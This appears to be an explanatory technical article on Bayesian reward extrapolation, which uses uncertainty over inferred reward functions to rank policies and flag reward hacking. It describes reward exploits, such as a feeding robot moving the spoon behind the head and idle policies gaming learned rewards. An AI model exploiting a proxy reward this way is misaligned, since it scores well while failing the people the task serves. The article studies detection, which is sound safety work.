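# Using Reward-Posterior Uncertainty to Rank Policies and Detect Reward Hacking

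## Inferred rewards and how a policy can exploit them

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what a demonstrator was trying to achieve from examples of their behaviour. It expresses that goal as a reward function, which gives each situation a number that is higher when things are going better. A second program, the agent, can then practise until it collects as much of this reward as it can. The examples never fully determine the reward function, so some methods keep a probability distribution over all the reward functions that fit. In 2020, researchers proposed using that distribution to check trained agents. If an agent's predicted score varies greatly between plausible reward functions, its high average may come from a flaw in the inferred reward rather than skill. It is still unclear how reliable this check is.

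### Learning a game without seeing the score

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained agents to play eight Atari games from recordings alone. One was Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. For each game, they took twelve recorded episodes from players of varying skill and ranked them from worst to best. The players were programs saved at intervals during training. They masked the score and the number of lives, so the learner saw only the play and the ranking.

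A *state* is what the agent sees at one moment, here a stack of four consecutive screen images. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each joystick action in each state. One play-through produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many treatments shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below one. Because both the game and the policy involve chance, people judge a policy by its expected return, the average over the trajectories it tends to produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from trajectories.

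A label that marks which of two trajectories is better is a *pairwise preference*, and twelve ranked recordings contain 66 of them. To get from preferences to rewards, Brown and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. With R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ,

P(τ₂ is better than τ₁) = exp R(τ₂) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)).

If two clips have equal returns, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A clip whose return is higher by 1 has a probability of about 73%, and one whose return is higher by 3 has about 95%. A neural network supplied the reward for each state, and training adjusted the network until the formula gave high probability to the actual preferences. For most games, the training data was 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. A reinforcement-learning agent then trained on the network's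 reward for 50 million frames and beat the best recording in seven of the eight games.

This method, T-REX, returns a single reward function, while a Bayesian method returns a distribution over reward functions. The Bayesian method multiplies a prior P(R), the plausibility of each reward function before any data, by the likelihood P(D | R), the probability of the data D if R were the true reward, and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the *reward posterior*, P(R | D). The likelihood can be the Bradley–Terry formula multiplied over all the preferences. For unranked demonstrations, the usual likelihood models the demonstrator as "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that they pick better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, with a parameter β for how reliable they are. With either likelihood, reward functions that predict the data equally well keep the same relative odds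 they had in the prior.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) gives two reasons why the posterior over rewards stays wide. First, the learner has only a limited set of demonstrations. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that more data would reduce it. Second, some reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, so more demonstrations of that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

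### Why many rewards fit

Some of the ambiguity in inferring a reward function from demonstrations is trivial. A constant reward function makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Rankings of clips rule out the constant reward, because it gives two clips of equal length the same return and so can't explain a preference between them.

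The ambiguity that matters concerns the reward in states the data doesn't cover. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. If the data are trajectories of an optimal policy, the reward is almost unconstrained in states that policy never visits. The only restriction is that leaving the policy's path must not become worthwhile, so a high reward in those states has to be offset by a penalty for reaching them. This freedom does no harm if the goal is only to copy the optimal policy. But if the goal is to evaluate a different policy that visits those states, its return could be almost anything up to the optimal policy's.

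Rankings are more informative in principle. Even if a perfect judge ranked every possible trajectory in the game, some ambiguity about the reward would remain, but the ambiguity that the paper proves is mostly harmless. The reward could still be rescaled, changed in states that no play can reach, or given a bonus for entering a state that is taken back on leaving, so that the bonuses cancel over the whole trajectory. None of these changes alters which policy is best. The paper's theorem gives a minimum, so further ambiguity may exist, and the paper notes that an ordering alone is not enough to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance. Twelve recordings of mediocre Breakout are also a small fraction of all possible trajectories. They compare the screens that weak players reach, and the paper leaves to future work how much a data set of that size can reveal.

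### How optimization finds the gaps

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested, under favorable conditions, whether a learned reward that is right about thousands of comparisons is also roughly right elsewhere. They trained reward networks on 52,326 pairwise preferences for each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a point, spooning food into a person's mouth, and scratching an itch. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the outcome against it. For each task, they then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

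| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 vs 3.4 | −42.7 vs −5.6 | 10% vs 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 vs 124.0 | −27.4 vs 128.9 | 60% vs 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 vs 10.3 | −47.2 vs 248.4 | 1% vs 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policy trained on it a higher return than the good policy in all three tasks, which rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning had simply failed to find a good policy. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In most of the training trajectories for the feeding robot, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth is the same as how far in front of the mouth it is. The network had learned to penalize the second quantity, so a spoon behind the head scored better than a spoon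 in the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the head.

Training tends to lead a policy into states where the learned reward is too high. The learned reward is about right in states that the data cover, but elsewhere it is too high in some states and too low in others. Optimizing for return favors policies that pass through the overrated states over those that pass through the underrated ones, so the harder the optimization, the more of the chosen policy's predicted return is error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes a similar problem in language models, where accurate prediction on the distribution of responses used for training does not guarantee accuracy on the distribution that the optimized model produces. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the pattern in a traffic simulation, where the policy that exploited its reward left cars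 standing indefinitely on on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy scores highly under the learned reward but does badly at the intended task. Such a policy is called an *exploit*. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a homeowner wants three rooms cleaned and cares equally about each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. They prove that when every randomized policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically.

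No reward learned from a dozen recordings will meet that standard. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the learned reward is safe for the particular policy being evaluated than whether it is safe in general.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An invented example with the feeding robot shows how keeping more than one candidate reward can expose an exploit. Let d be the distance in centimetres by which the spoon is in front of the mouth, and let reward A be −|d| and reward B be −d. At 20, 10 and 0 centimetres in front, both rewards are −20, −10 and 0, so no feeding attempt from the front can distinguish them. With the spoon 30 centimetres behind the mouth, d is −30, so A is −30 and B is +30. A learner that kept only B would send the spoon behind the head and have no uncertainty about that plan's reward. A learner that kept both would have two rewards that agree on all the examples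 but differ by 60 points on this plan.

The proposal generalizes this by keeping all the rewards that fit the data, computing a policy's return under each, and distrusting a policy whose return depends on which reward is true. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version that works on Atari games, called Bayesian reward extrapolation. It judges a policy by its value at risk, a pessimistic percentile of its return across the reward posterior.

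The idea is older than the Atari work. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats an engineer's hand-written reward function as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. Her reward function works on test maps made of dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava, which those maps did not include.

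The inference assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that scores well under her true reward on the maps she had in mind. The probability that she writes reward w̃ when her true reward is w* is proportional to exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces on those maps). Bayes' theorem converts this into a posterior over w*. Since her maps have no lava, a true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so her choice of w̃ is no evidence for either. The posterior therefore narrows down the reward for grass but leaves the reward for lava as uncertain as it was under the prior. The robot draws a sample of rewards from the posterior and takes the path whose worst return across the sample is highest. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

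Planning for the worst case is essential here because maximizing the expected return over the posterior is the same as maximizing the return under the average reward, which ignores the uncertainty. In the feeding example, if A and B are equally likely, putting the spoon behind the head averages 0, the same as feeding the person.

In the experiments, about 5% of each test map was lava. A second scenario modelled reward hacking directly, using two sensors that agreed on all of Alice's maps but disagreed on lava. One sensor's readings for lava resembled those for grass, and the other's resembled those for a target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The method avoided lava reliably when a feature marked each terrain type. It also did well when terrain was reflected only indirectly in 50 raw sensor values, but got worse when Alice defined her reward on the output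 of a terrain classifier.

Only differences in reward are meaningful, so a worst-case comparison needs a reference behaviour that all the sampled rewards score the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the average behaviour on the training maps worked best. This choice affects everything built on the work, because it makes doing roughly what worked on those maps the safe default, and any unfamiliar behaviour has to be justified against it.

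### Improvement or exploit

They also acknowledge that a robot that plans this way avoids good things nobody tested, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as lava. That limitation is acceptable for Alice, whose robot already had a decent route, but not for an agent that learns from weak players, because the agent is meant to go beyond what they demonstrated.

The 2019 Atari scores show how much is at stake. In Breakout the best recording scored 32 and the agent of Brown and colleagues averaged 221.3, so it must have spent much of its time on screens that no recording contained. In Q\*bert the best recording scored 800 and the agent averaged 32,345.8, about forty times as much. It did this with a repeatable trick, luring Coily, the snake that chases the player, off the edge of the board, and the demonstrations never showed the trick. In Hero the best recording scored 13,235 and the agent scored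 nothing at all. When the researchers compared predicted with actual returns on trajectories beyond the demonstrations, the learned reward did poorly in both Q\*bert and Hero. Poor extrapolation went with the best result and with the worst. (Calling the Q\*bert trick an improvement also assumes that the game's score is the intended task, which is how these experiments count. A demonstrator who wanted to see the game played properly might call it an exploit.)

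The feeding example shows why the reward posterior alone can't distinguish reward hacking from real improvement. Suppose B is the true reward because the food was for somebody sitting behind. Then the plan that carries the spoon past the head really does improve on every demonstration, but the two candidate rewards still differ over it by the same 60 points. The data are the same whichever reward is true, so the posterior and the spread of the policy's return are the same too.

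A check that relies on the spread can therefore flag a policy that really improved (a *false alarm*) or pass an exploit (a *miss*). Misses happen when the plausible rewards are all wrong in the same direction. If the learner had never considered anything like reward A, for example, the plausible rewards would not have disagreed about the spoon behind the head. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that they don't expect their own method to work unless the prior puts weight on something close to the true reward.

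The check is useful only if the plausible rewards tend to disagree more about exploits than about real improvements. Bayes' theorem does not guarantee this. Whether it holds in a given game depends on which features the rewards can use and which trajectories people ranked.

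## Computing a distribution over a policy's return

Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX) computes a policy's return under thousands of sampled reward functions and summarises the results with an average and a low percentile. The percentile comes from earlier work on tasks small enough to solve again for every reward function considered. Most of what is new in Bayesian REX is there to avoid solving the task repeatedly.

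### Bounds from a few demonstrations

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how a robot could know whether it had learned well enough from a few demonstrations. Their example was a hospital robot that learns to lift a patient out of bed by watching. Before deploying it, the hospital would want an upper bound on how much worse the robot's policy is than the best possible one. If the bound were too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

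They sampled from the reward posterior with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. It uses the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b)).

Here Q_R(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for R, and the sum runs over all available actions. The demonstrator acts at random when β is zero and almost never makes a mistake when β is very large. The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of this probability over all recorded state-action pairs.

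For each sampled reward function, Brown and Niekum computed a *policy loss*: the return of the best policy for that reward minus the return of the *evaluation policy*, the policy they were judging. They sorted the losses and took a high percentile, such as the 95th, known in finance as the value at risk. A percentile from a finite sample can be too low by chance, so they used a loss slightly higher in the sorted list. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, they would use the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th.

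They tested this on 200 random 9×9 grid worlds with eight terrain types, whose values the learner had to infer. They had chosen the true values, so they could check that the bound for the 95th percentile was high enough about 98% of the time. An older bound would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what theirs gave from one. The accuracy depended on β. When the demonstrator made a random move 20% of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the inference treated mistakes as deliberate choices and the bounds were often too low.

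A driving simulation shows the benefit of using the posterior. The learner had to rank three policies from a single demonstration, 100 steps of driving that changed lanes at random and never hit anything. One policy never crashed but preferred the right-hand lane, another changed lanes at random without regard to other cars, and the third tried to hit them. A simpler bound, which assumes the most damaging reward function whether or not it fits the demonstration, ranked the random driver first, the driver trying to crash second and the careful driver last. The careful driver used the lanes in different proportions from the demonstrator, and a reward based only on lane preferences would penalise that heavily. The value-at-risk bound ranked all three correctly. Consistently avoiding other cars is very unlikely under a reward that ignores collisions, so such rewards have very little probability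 in the posterior.

### Why this doesn't work for Atari

Brown and Niekum list heavy computation among the main drawbacks of their method. The sampler needs Q_R for every reward function it tries, which means solving the task for each one. This is quick on a small grid, especially because the sampler can start from the solution for the previous reward. In an Atari game, it means training a reinforcement-learning agent. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample would take more than ten hours on an NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century, and the sampling is hard to parallelize because each sample starts from the one before.

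The bound does not depend on where the samples come from. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up that used the bound to choose which questions to ask a demonstrator, notes that the sampling approach can estimate value at risk for any distribution over rewards. A fast likelihood could therefore replace the slow one.

Bayesian REX replaces the likelihood used in standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the pairwise preferences. The parameter β multiplies each return and measures confidence in the preference labels. It is set to 1 in the Atari experiments. Evaluating the likelihood for a new reward function only requires adding up that reward along the recorded trajectories, without solving or running the game.

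Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with the slower Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on 100 random grids small enough for both methods. They gave the older method optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX the same number of ranked random trajectories. With two trajectories, the older method's average policy loss was 0.044 and Bayesian REX's was 1.779, since two ranked trajectories give only one comparison. With ten, both losses were about 0.02. When both methods received only ranked random trajectories, the older one did badly at every sample size because it assumes that the demonstrator plays well. When both received only optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX had to treat random play as the worse half of each pair, and the older method did better (0.006 against 0.034 with thirty demonstrations). The older method is therefore still the better choice for a small task with a few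 excellent demonstrations, while Bayesian REX is better suited to Atari with twelve mediocre recordings.

### Reducing the screen to 64 numbers

Even with a fast likelihood, sampling every parameter of a deep reward network would be slow. Each new candidate would mean passing every frame of the recordings through the network again. Brown and colleagues therefore train a network once and then freeze all of it except the last layer. The frozen part turns a state (four greyscale images, each 84 pixels square) into a list of 64 numbers, the embedding φ(s). The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

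R(s) = wᵀφ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₆₄φ₆₄(s).

Only the 64 weights in w differ from one sampled reward to the next.

The embedding has to contain whatever matters for the reward, and the learner can't see the score. So the network trains on the twelve recordings with five tasks at once:

- Given the embeddings of two successive states, predict the action the player took between them. This needs information about how the player moves.
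- Given an embedding and an action, predict the next embedding, five times in a row. This needs information about short-term changes in the game.
- Given two states from one recording, predict how many steps apart they are, which needs information about long-term progress.
- Given the embedding, reconstruct the original images.
- Given clips from two recordings, predict which recording ranks higher. This is the T-REX task from 2019.

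Every task except image reconstruction has only a single layer on top of the embedding, which encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, a workshop version of the same method, Brown and Niekum (2019) used features from networks trained only on the ranking task. In some games the resulting posterior was a poor guide to which policies were better, and they suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings. The later comparison gives that some support, though not in every game. In Beam Rider, where the player shoots down waves of alien ships, agents scored at least 5,500 points with all five tasks, around 4,000 with the ranking task alone and under 200 with only the other four. In Space Invaders the ranking task alone did better than all five together.

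Some of the 64 features seem to track events in the game. In Enduro, a racing game, certain features rise when the player's car overtakes another, and others fall when another car overtakes the player's. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produces a small spike, but many features also drift steadily as the game goes on, so they partly track elapsed time. If an event doesn't affect the embedding, no choice of weights can reward it. The sampler also holds the network fixed, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves.

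### Sampling the weights

The weights need a fixed scale. If some w ranks every pair correctly, doubling it doubles the gap in return within each pair and makes every preference more probable, so without a limit the likelihood would keep rising as the weights grew. Brown and colleagues require the squares of the 64 weights to sum to 1. Each candidate reward is then a point on the surface of a sphere, and the returns of different policies can be compared under it. The workshop version instead required the absolute values to sum to 1.

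The sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when it is easy to compare the probabilities of two points but hard to compute the normalizing constant. It starts from a random point on the sphere. At each step it adds a small random amount to every weight, rescales the result to length 1, and compares the posterior probability of the new point with that of the current one. If the new point is more probable, the sampler moves there. If it is 0.3 times as probable, the sampler moves there with probability 0.3 and otherwise counts the current point again. Over a long run, it visits each region of the sphere in proportion to the region's posterior probability.

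Each step takes little computation because the reward is linear in w. The return of a recording is the sum of wᵀφ(s) over its states, which equals wᵀ applied to the sum of the embeddings. The sampler can therefore add up each recording's embeddings once and store the twelve totals. After that, evaluating a new candidate takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications plus the Bradley–Terry formula for 66 pairs. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics card.

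In the Atari experiments, the chain ran for 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 5,000, which still reflect the random starting point, and kept every twentieth step after that, leaving 9,750 samples. These samples are not independent because the chain moves only a short distance between them. The random amounts have a standard deviation of 0.005 in all games but one, so one step turns the weight vector by about two degrees and twenty steps turn it by about ten. Brown and colleagues acknowledge assuming that 200,000 steps are enough for the chain to cover the posterior adequately. The workshop paper's evidence for this is a plot of three weights that appear to vary freely.

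The appendix to the 2020 paper defines the prior with a formula that allows a weight vector w only if exp(β wᵀΦ₁) is less than zero, where Φ₁ is the summed embedding of the worst demonstration. An exponential is never negative, so this would rule out every reward. Brown's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeats the formula. Both texts also describe the prior clearly in words, as uniform over the weight vectors that give the worst demonstration a non-negative return.

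The prior removes half of the sphere, whereas Brown and colleagues say that it only shifts the range of returns and leaves the likelihood ratios alone. Adding the same amount to every trajectory's return does leave the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, but a reward of the form wᵀφ(s) has no separate constant that could do this. The prior removes some rewards that give a small penalty for every step and a positive reward only for real progress, because a weak player might never make up for the penalties. A policy that does nothing for a long time would also look bad under these rewards.

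### One set of feature counts for every reward

The same linearity makes it cheap to evaluate a policy. Let Φ be the policy's *feature counts*, the expected sum of φ(s) over an episode. Its expected return under weights w is

V = E[Σ wᵀφ(s)] = wᵀ E[Σ φ(s)] = wᵀΦ.

Φ does not depend on w. Brown and colleagues estimate it by letting the policy play 100 episodes and averaging the summed embeddings. If W is a matrix with one sampled weight vector in each row, WΦ gives the policy's return under each sampled reward. Without linearity, the policy would have to be evaluated separately under each sampled reward. The calculation uses only the states the policy visits, so the policy can come from anywhere, including a handwritten program.

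The table illustrates the arithmetic with an invented version of Breakout that has two features, bricks broken and time survived. Each row is one of five sampled weight vectors of length 1.

| Weights (bricks, time) | Weak player, Φ = (2, 2) | Better player, Φ = (10, 8) | Idle policy, Φ = (0, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 2.5 | 11.8 | 28.0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 2.8 | 12.8 | 60.0 |
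| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 12.4 | 80.0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.4 | 3.2 | −60.0 |
| Mean | 2.1 | 10.0 | 21.6 |
| Lowest | 0.4 | 3.2 | −60.0 |

All five rewards rank the better player above the weak one, so comparing those two players could not distinguish between the rewards. The idle policy has the highest mean return but also the lowest worst-case return, because one of the five rewards penalizes it for time.

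The average of the returns in WΦ is the *posterior mean return*, and their 5th percentile is the *0.05-VaR*. With 9,750 samples, the 0.05-VaR is about the 488th lowest return. The *posterior spread* is how widely the returns vary, and it depends on the direction of Φ as well as on the posterior.

The mean can't reveal an exploit by itself, because it is the policy's return under the average reward. Brown and colleagues train one of their Atari agents, the *mean policy*, on that average reward, and another, the *MAP policy*, on the single most probable reward in the sample. Reinforcement learning directly raises the mean policy's posterior mean return, so we should expect a high value whether or not the policy plays well. The 5th percentile also depends on rewards not used in training.

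### What the lower bound claims

Brown and colleagues state the goal formally as a lower bound L, computed from the demonstrations and preferences D, such that

Pr(V(π, R*) ≥ L(π, D)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V(π, R*) is the return of policy π under the true reward R* and δ is 0.05. The 5th percentile satisfies this if the probability is the posterior probability. It means that, given the data and the modelling assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true reward is one under which the policy's return is at least L.

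The 95% refers to uncertainty about the reward function, not to luck during play. Each entry in WΦ is an average over episodes, so a policy that usually does well but sometimes loses immediately can still have a high 0.05-VaR. We could expect 95 out of 100 such bounds to be correct only if true rewards occurred about as often as the prior and the likelihood imply. This roughly held in the 2017 grid worlds because the researchers drew the true weights at random from the same set of weights that the prior covered, but no one can arrange that for Atari. Brown and colleagues say their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler explores the posterior well and the preferences are accurate.

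The Atari version also drops two parts of the original method. It reads the percentile straight from the sorted list, without moving a few places along to allow for the finite sample. This probably matters little with thousands of samples, although neighbouring samples are so alike that the effective number is smaller. The bigger change is that it bounds the return instead of the loss relative to the best policy. Computing that loss would require finding the best policy for every sampled reward, which the method is designed to avoid.

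The numbers therefore have no natural zero. A loss of 0 means that a policy is optimal, but a 0.05-VaR of 5 can only be interpreted by comparing it with another policy's VaR. Brown and Niekum similarly note in the workshop paper that their results are most useful for comparing policies, because they don't know the scale of the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a reference behaviour for the same reason.

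### When to flag a policy

Brown and colleagues compare a suspect policy's numbers with those of four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real game score. They do not give a threshold below which a 0.05-VaR should count as a warning. In the clearest case, they point out that the suspect policy has a high mean but a much lower 0.05-VaR than A, the weakest of the four.

A rule that follows this practice, though they do not state it, needs a set of reference policies whose quality is already known. It flags a policy if both of these are true:

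1. its posterior mean return is higher than that of the best reference policy, and
2. its 0.05-VaR is lower than that of the worst reference policy.

The policies of concern meet both conditions. They look better on average than everything known to be good, but worse than everything known to be bad under a small but not negligible share of the plausible rewards. A policy that meets only the first condition may be a real improvement, while one that meets only the second looks mediocre on average and risky, so nobody choosing by the mean would pick it. The rule uses only the order of the numbers, so rescaling the weights doesn't change the result. It does depend on the choice of references, and a very poor worst reference makes a policy harder to flag.

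In the invented Breakout, with the lowest return replacing the 5th percentile and the two players as references, the rule flags the idle policy. Its mean of 21.6 is above the better player's 10.0, and its lowest return of −60 is below the weak player's 0.4. A much stronger player with feature counts of (40, 30) would have a mean of 39.8 and a lowest return of 14, and would pass. If that player broke the same 40 bricks but survived as long as the idle policy, its feature counts would be (40, 100). Its mean would be 54.9 and its lowest return −28, so the rule would flag it too.

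## Why the spread widens, and when it stays narrow

In the invented Breakout example, the rule flagged the idle policy, but it also flagged a player who broke 40 bricks and survived just as long. Both results follow from the calculation of posterior spread, which depends on how large a policy's feature counts are and how well the preferences constrain the reward weights in the direction of those counts.

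### The variance formula

Let w̄ be the average weight vector in the posterior. Under any particular w, the return of a policy with feature counts Φ differs from its posterior mean return by (w − w̄)ᵀΦ. The variance is the average square of that difference:

Var(wᵀΦ) = E[((w − w̄)ᵀΦ)²] = Φᵀ E[(w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ] Φ = ΦᵀΣΦ.

Φ comes out of the average because it does not depend on w. Σ is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, which is 64 × 64 in the Atari experiments. Its diagonal entries show how much each weight varies across the posterior, and the other entries show how pairs of weights vary together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the return.

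Feature counts add up over an episode. A policy that does the same thing for twice as long has twice the feature counts, four times the variance and twice the standard deviation. Long episodes therefore have wide spreads, even if the policy does nothing wrong.

The spread depends on the direction of a policy's feature counts as well as their length. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two returns, wᵀ(Φ₂ − Φ₁), so a preference gives information about w only along the difference between two recordings' feature counts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore treats reward learning as a regression on feature differences. Twelve recordings have at most eleven independent differences, and the prior, which requires the worst recording to have a non-negative return, adds at most one more direction. Since there are 64 weights, at least 52 directions remain about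 which neither the preferences nor the prior give any information. Along each of these, positive and negative weights are equally probable and average to zero. If a policy's feature counts move in such a direction, its spread grows but its posterior mean return stays the same.

A policy can therefore get a high mean only by collecting more of something already in the recordings. An idle Atari policy does this by surviving, since better players also tend to survive longer.

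### A game with two features

Suppose a game has two features, time alive and points, and the true reward counts only points. A reward function is a unit vector of weights, w = (cos θ, sin θ), and the prior over θ is uniform. Assume the preferences are noise-free, so that misranking a single pair rules out a reward function, and those that remain are equally probable. The Bradley–Terry posterior approaches this uniform distribution as β grows.

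Suppose three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, have feature counts (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) for time alive and points. Each step up the ranking adds equal amounts of time and points, so with reward weights (cos θ, sin θ), all the preferences reduce to one condition, cos θ + sin θ > 0. This holds for angles between −45° and 135°. The range includes the reward that counts only time, at 0°, and the reward that counts only points, at 90°. It also includes rewards that penalize points, below 0°, and rewards that penalize staying alive, above 90°. Every reward in this range already gives the worst demonstration a positive return, so the prior that Brown and colleagues used would change nothing.

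The preferences show that more of both features together is better, but not how much one is worth in terms of the other. In Brown and Niekum's navigation task, a single demonstration likewise showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not by how much. The policy derived from the most likely reward treated red as only slightly worse, while a policy they adjusted step by step to reduce its value at risk avoided red.

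The first of two new policies, the idle policy, is an exploit. It stays alive for 1,000 units of time and scores nothing, so its feature counts are (1000, 0). The second, the skilled policy, is a real improvement. It survives exactly as long as the best demonstrator and scores ten times as many points, so its feature counts are (3, 30).

The idle policy's return is 1000 cos θ. Over the allowed range, cos θ averages √2/π, or about 0.45, so the mean return is 450. Its returns are lowest near 135°. The range is 180° wide, so the lowest 5% of returns fall in the last 9°, and the 0.05-VaR is 1000 cos 126°, about −588. The skilled policy's return is 3 cos θ + 30 sin θ, with a mean of 33 × 0.45, or 14.9. Its returns are lowest at the other end, where rewards penalize points, so its 0.05-VaR is the return at −36°, which is 3 cos 36° − 30 sin 36°, about −15.2. The best demonstration's return falls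 to zero at both ends, so the lowest 5% of returns fall in the 4.5° at each end, and the 0.05-VaR is 3√2 cos 85.5°, about 0.33.

| Policy | Feature counts (time, points) | Mean | Standard deviation | Rewards giving a negative return | 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst demonstration | (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0% | 0.11 |
| Best demonstration | (3, 3) | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0% | 0.33 |
| Idle policy | (1000, 0) | 450 | 545 | 25% | −588 |
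| Skilled policy | (3, 30) | 14.9 | 15.3 | 22% | −15.2 |

With the demonstrations as reference policies, the rule flags both new policies because each has a higher mean than the best demonstration and a lower 0.05-VaR than the worst. The flag on the idle policy is correct, but the flag on the skilled policy is a false alarm. The idle policy's mean and VaR are much larger in magnitude only because it runs for 1,000 units of time. If it ran for 30 units, its mean would be 13.5 and its 0.05-VaR would be −17.6, almost the same as the skilled policy's.

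The variance formula shows why the two look alike. Split a policy's feature counts into a part a along the line of the demonstrations, where time and points are equal, and a part b at right angles to it. The mean and variance are then

mean = (2/π)a ≈ 0.64a,

variance = (1/2 − 4/π²)a² + b²/2 ≈ 0.095a² + 0.5b².

The demonstrations all have b = 0. For the idle policy, a and b both have magnitude 707, and for the skilled policy their magnitudes are 23.3 and 19.1. The idle policy lies on the time side of the line and the skilled policy on the points side, but the variance depends on b squared, so the side makes no difference. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the rule catches a do-nothing policy in Beam Rider but also flags a strong policy in Breakout.

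### Distance from the evidence

Reversing every label would not change the spread. In the example, reversing the three preferences negates each allowed weight vector, which changes the sign of every mean but leaves Σ, and therefore every standard deviation, unchanged. In this sense, the spread measures how far a policy is from what people compared, rather than how bad it is.

The same idea appears in the theory of training language models on human preferences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is linear in fixed features, as in Bayesian REX. They summarize n comparisons by the matrix

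Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ,

where dᵢ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. Who won doesn't appear in it. Instead of sampling rewards, they fit the single most likely one and then subtract a penalty from a policy's predicted return. The penalty is proportional to

√((Φ − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(Φ − v)),

where Φ is the policy's average features, v is a reference vector, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. This has the same form as ΦᵀΣΦ, with the inverse of Σ_D in place of the posterior covariance. It is large when a policy differs from the reference in ways that few comparisons tested.

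They prove that this kind of caution can be necessary. In one problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best policy, however many comparisons it learns from. The penalized policy's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The theorem guarantees that the penalized policy does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well, but the guarantee is weak relative to a better policy that they cover badly. This justifies avoiding unfamiliar policies, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar policies are usually bad, which limits its use for detecting exploits.

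An example from the same paper shows why the penalty needs a reference vector v. Suppose people compare two options with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The options differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons give no information about the first weight. Without a reference, the penalty on the first option grows without limit as λ shrinks. This growth is misleading, because both options have the same value for the first feature, so its weight can't affect which is better. If v is (1, 0), the penalty is at most 1. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

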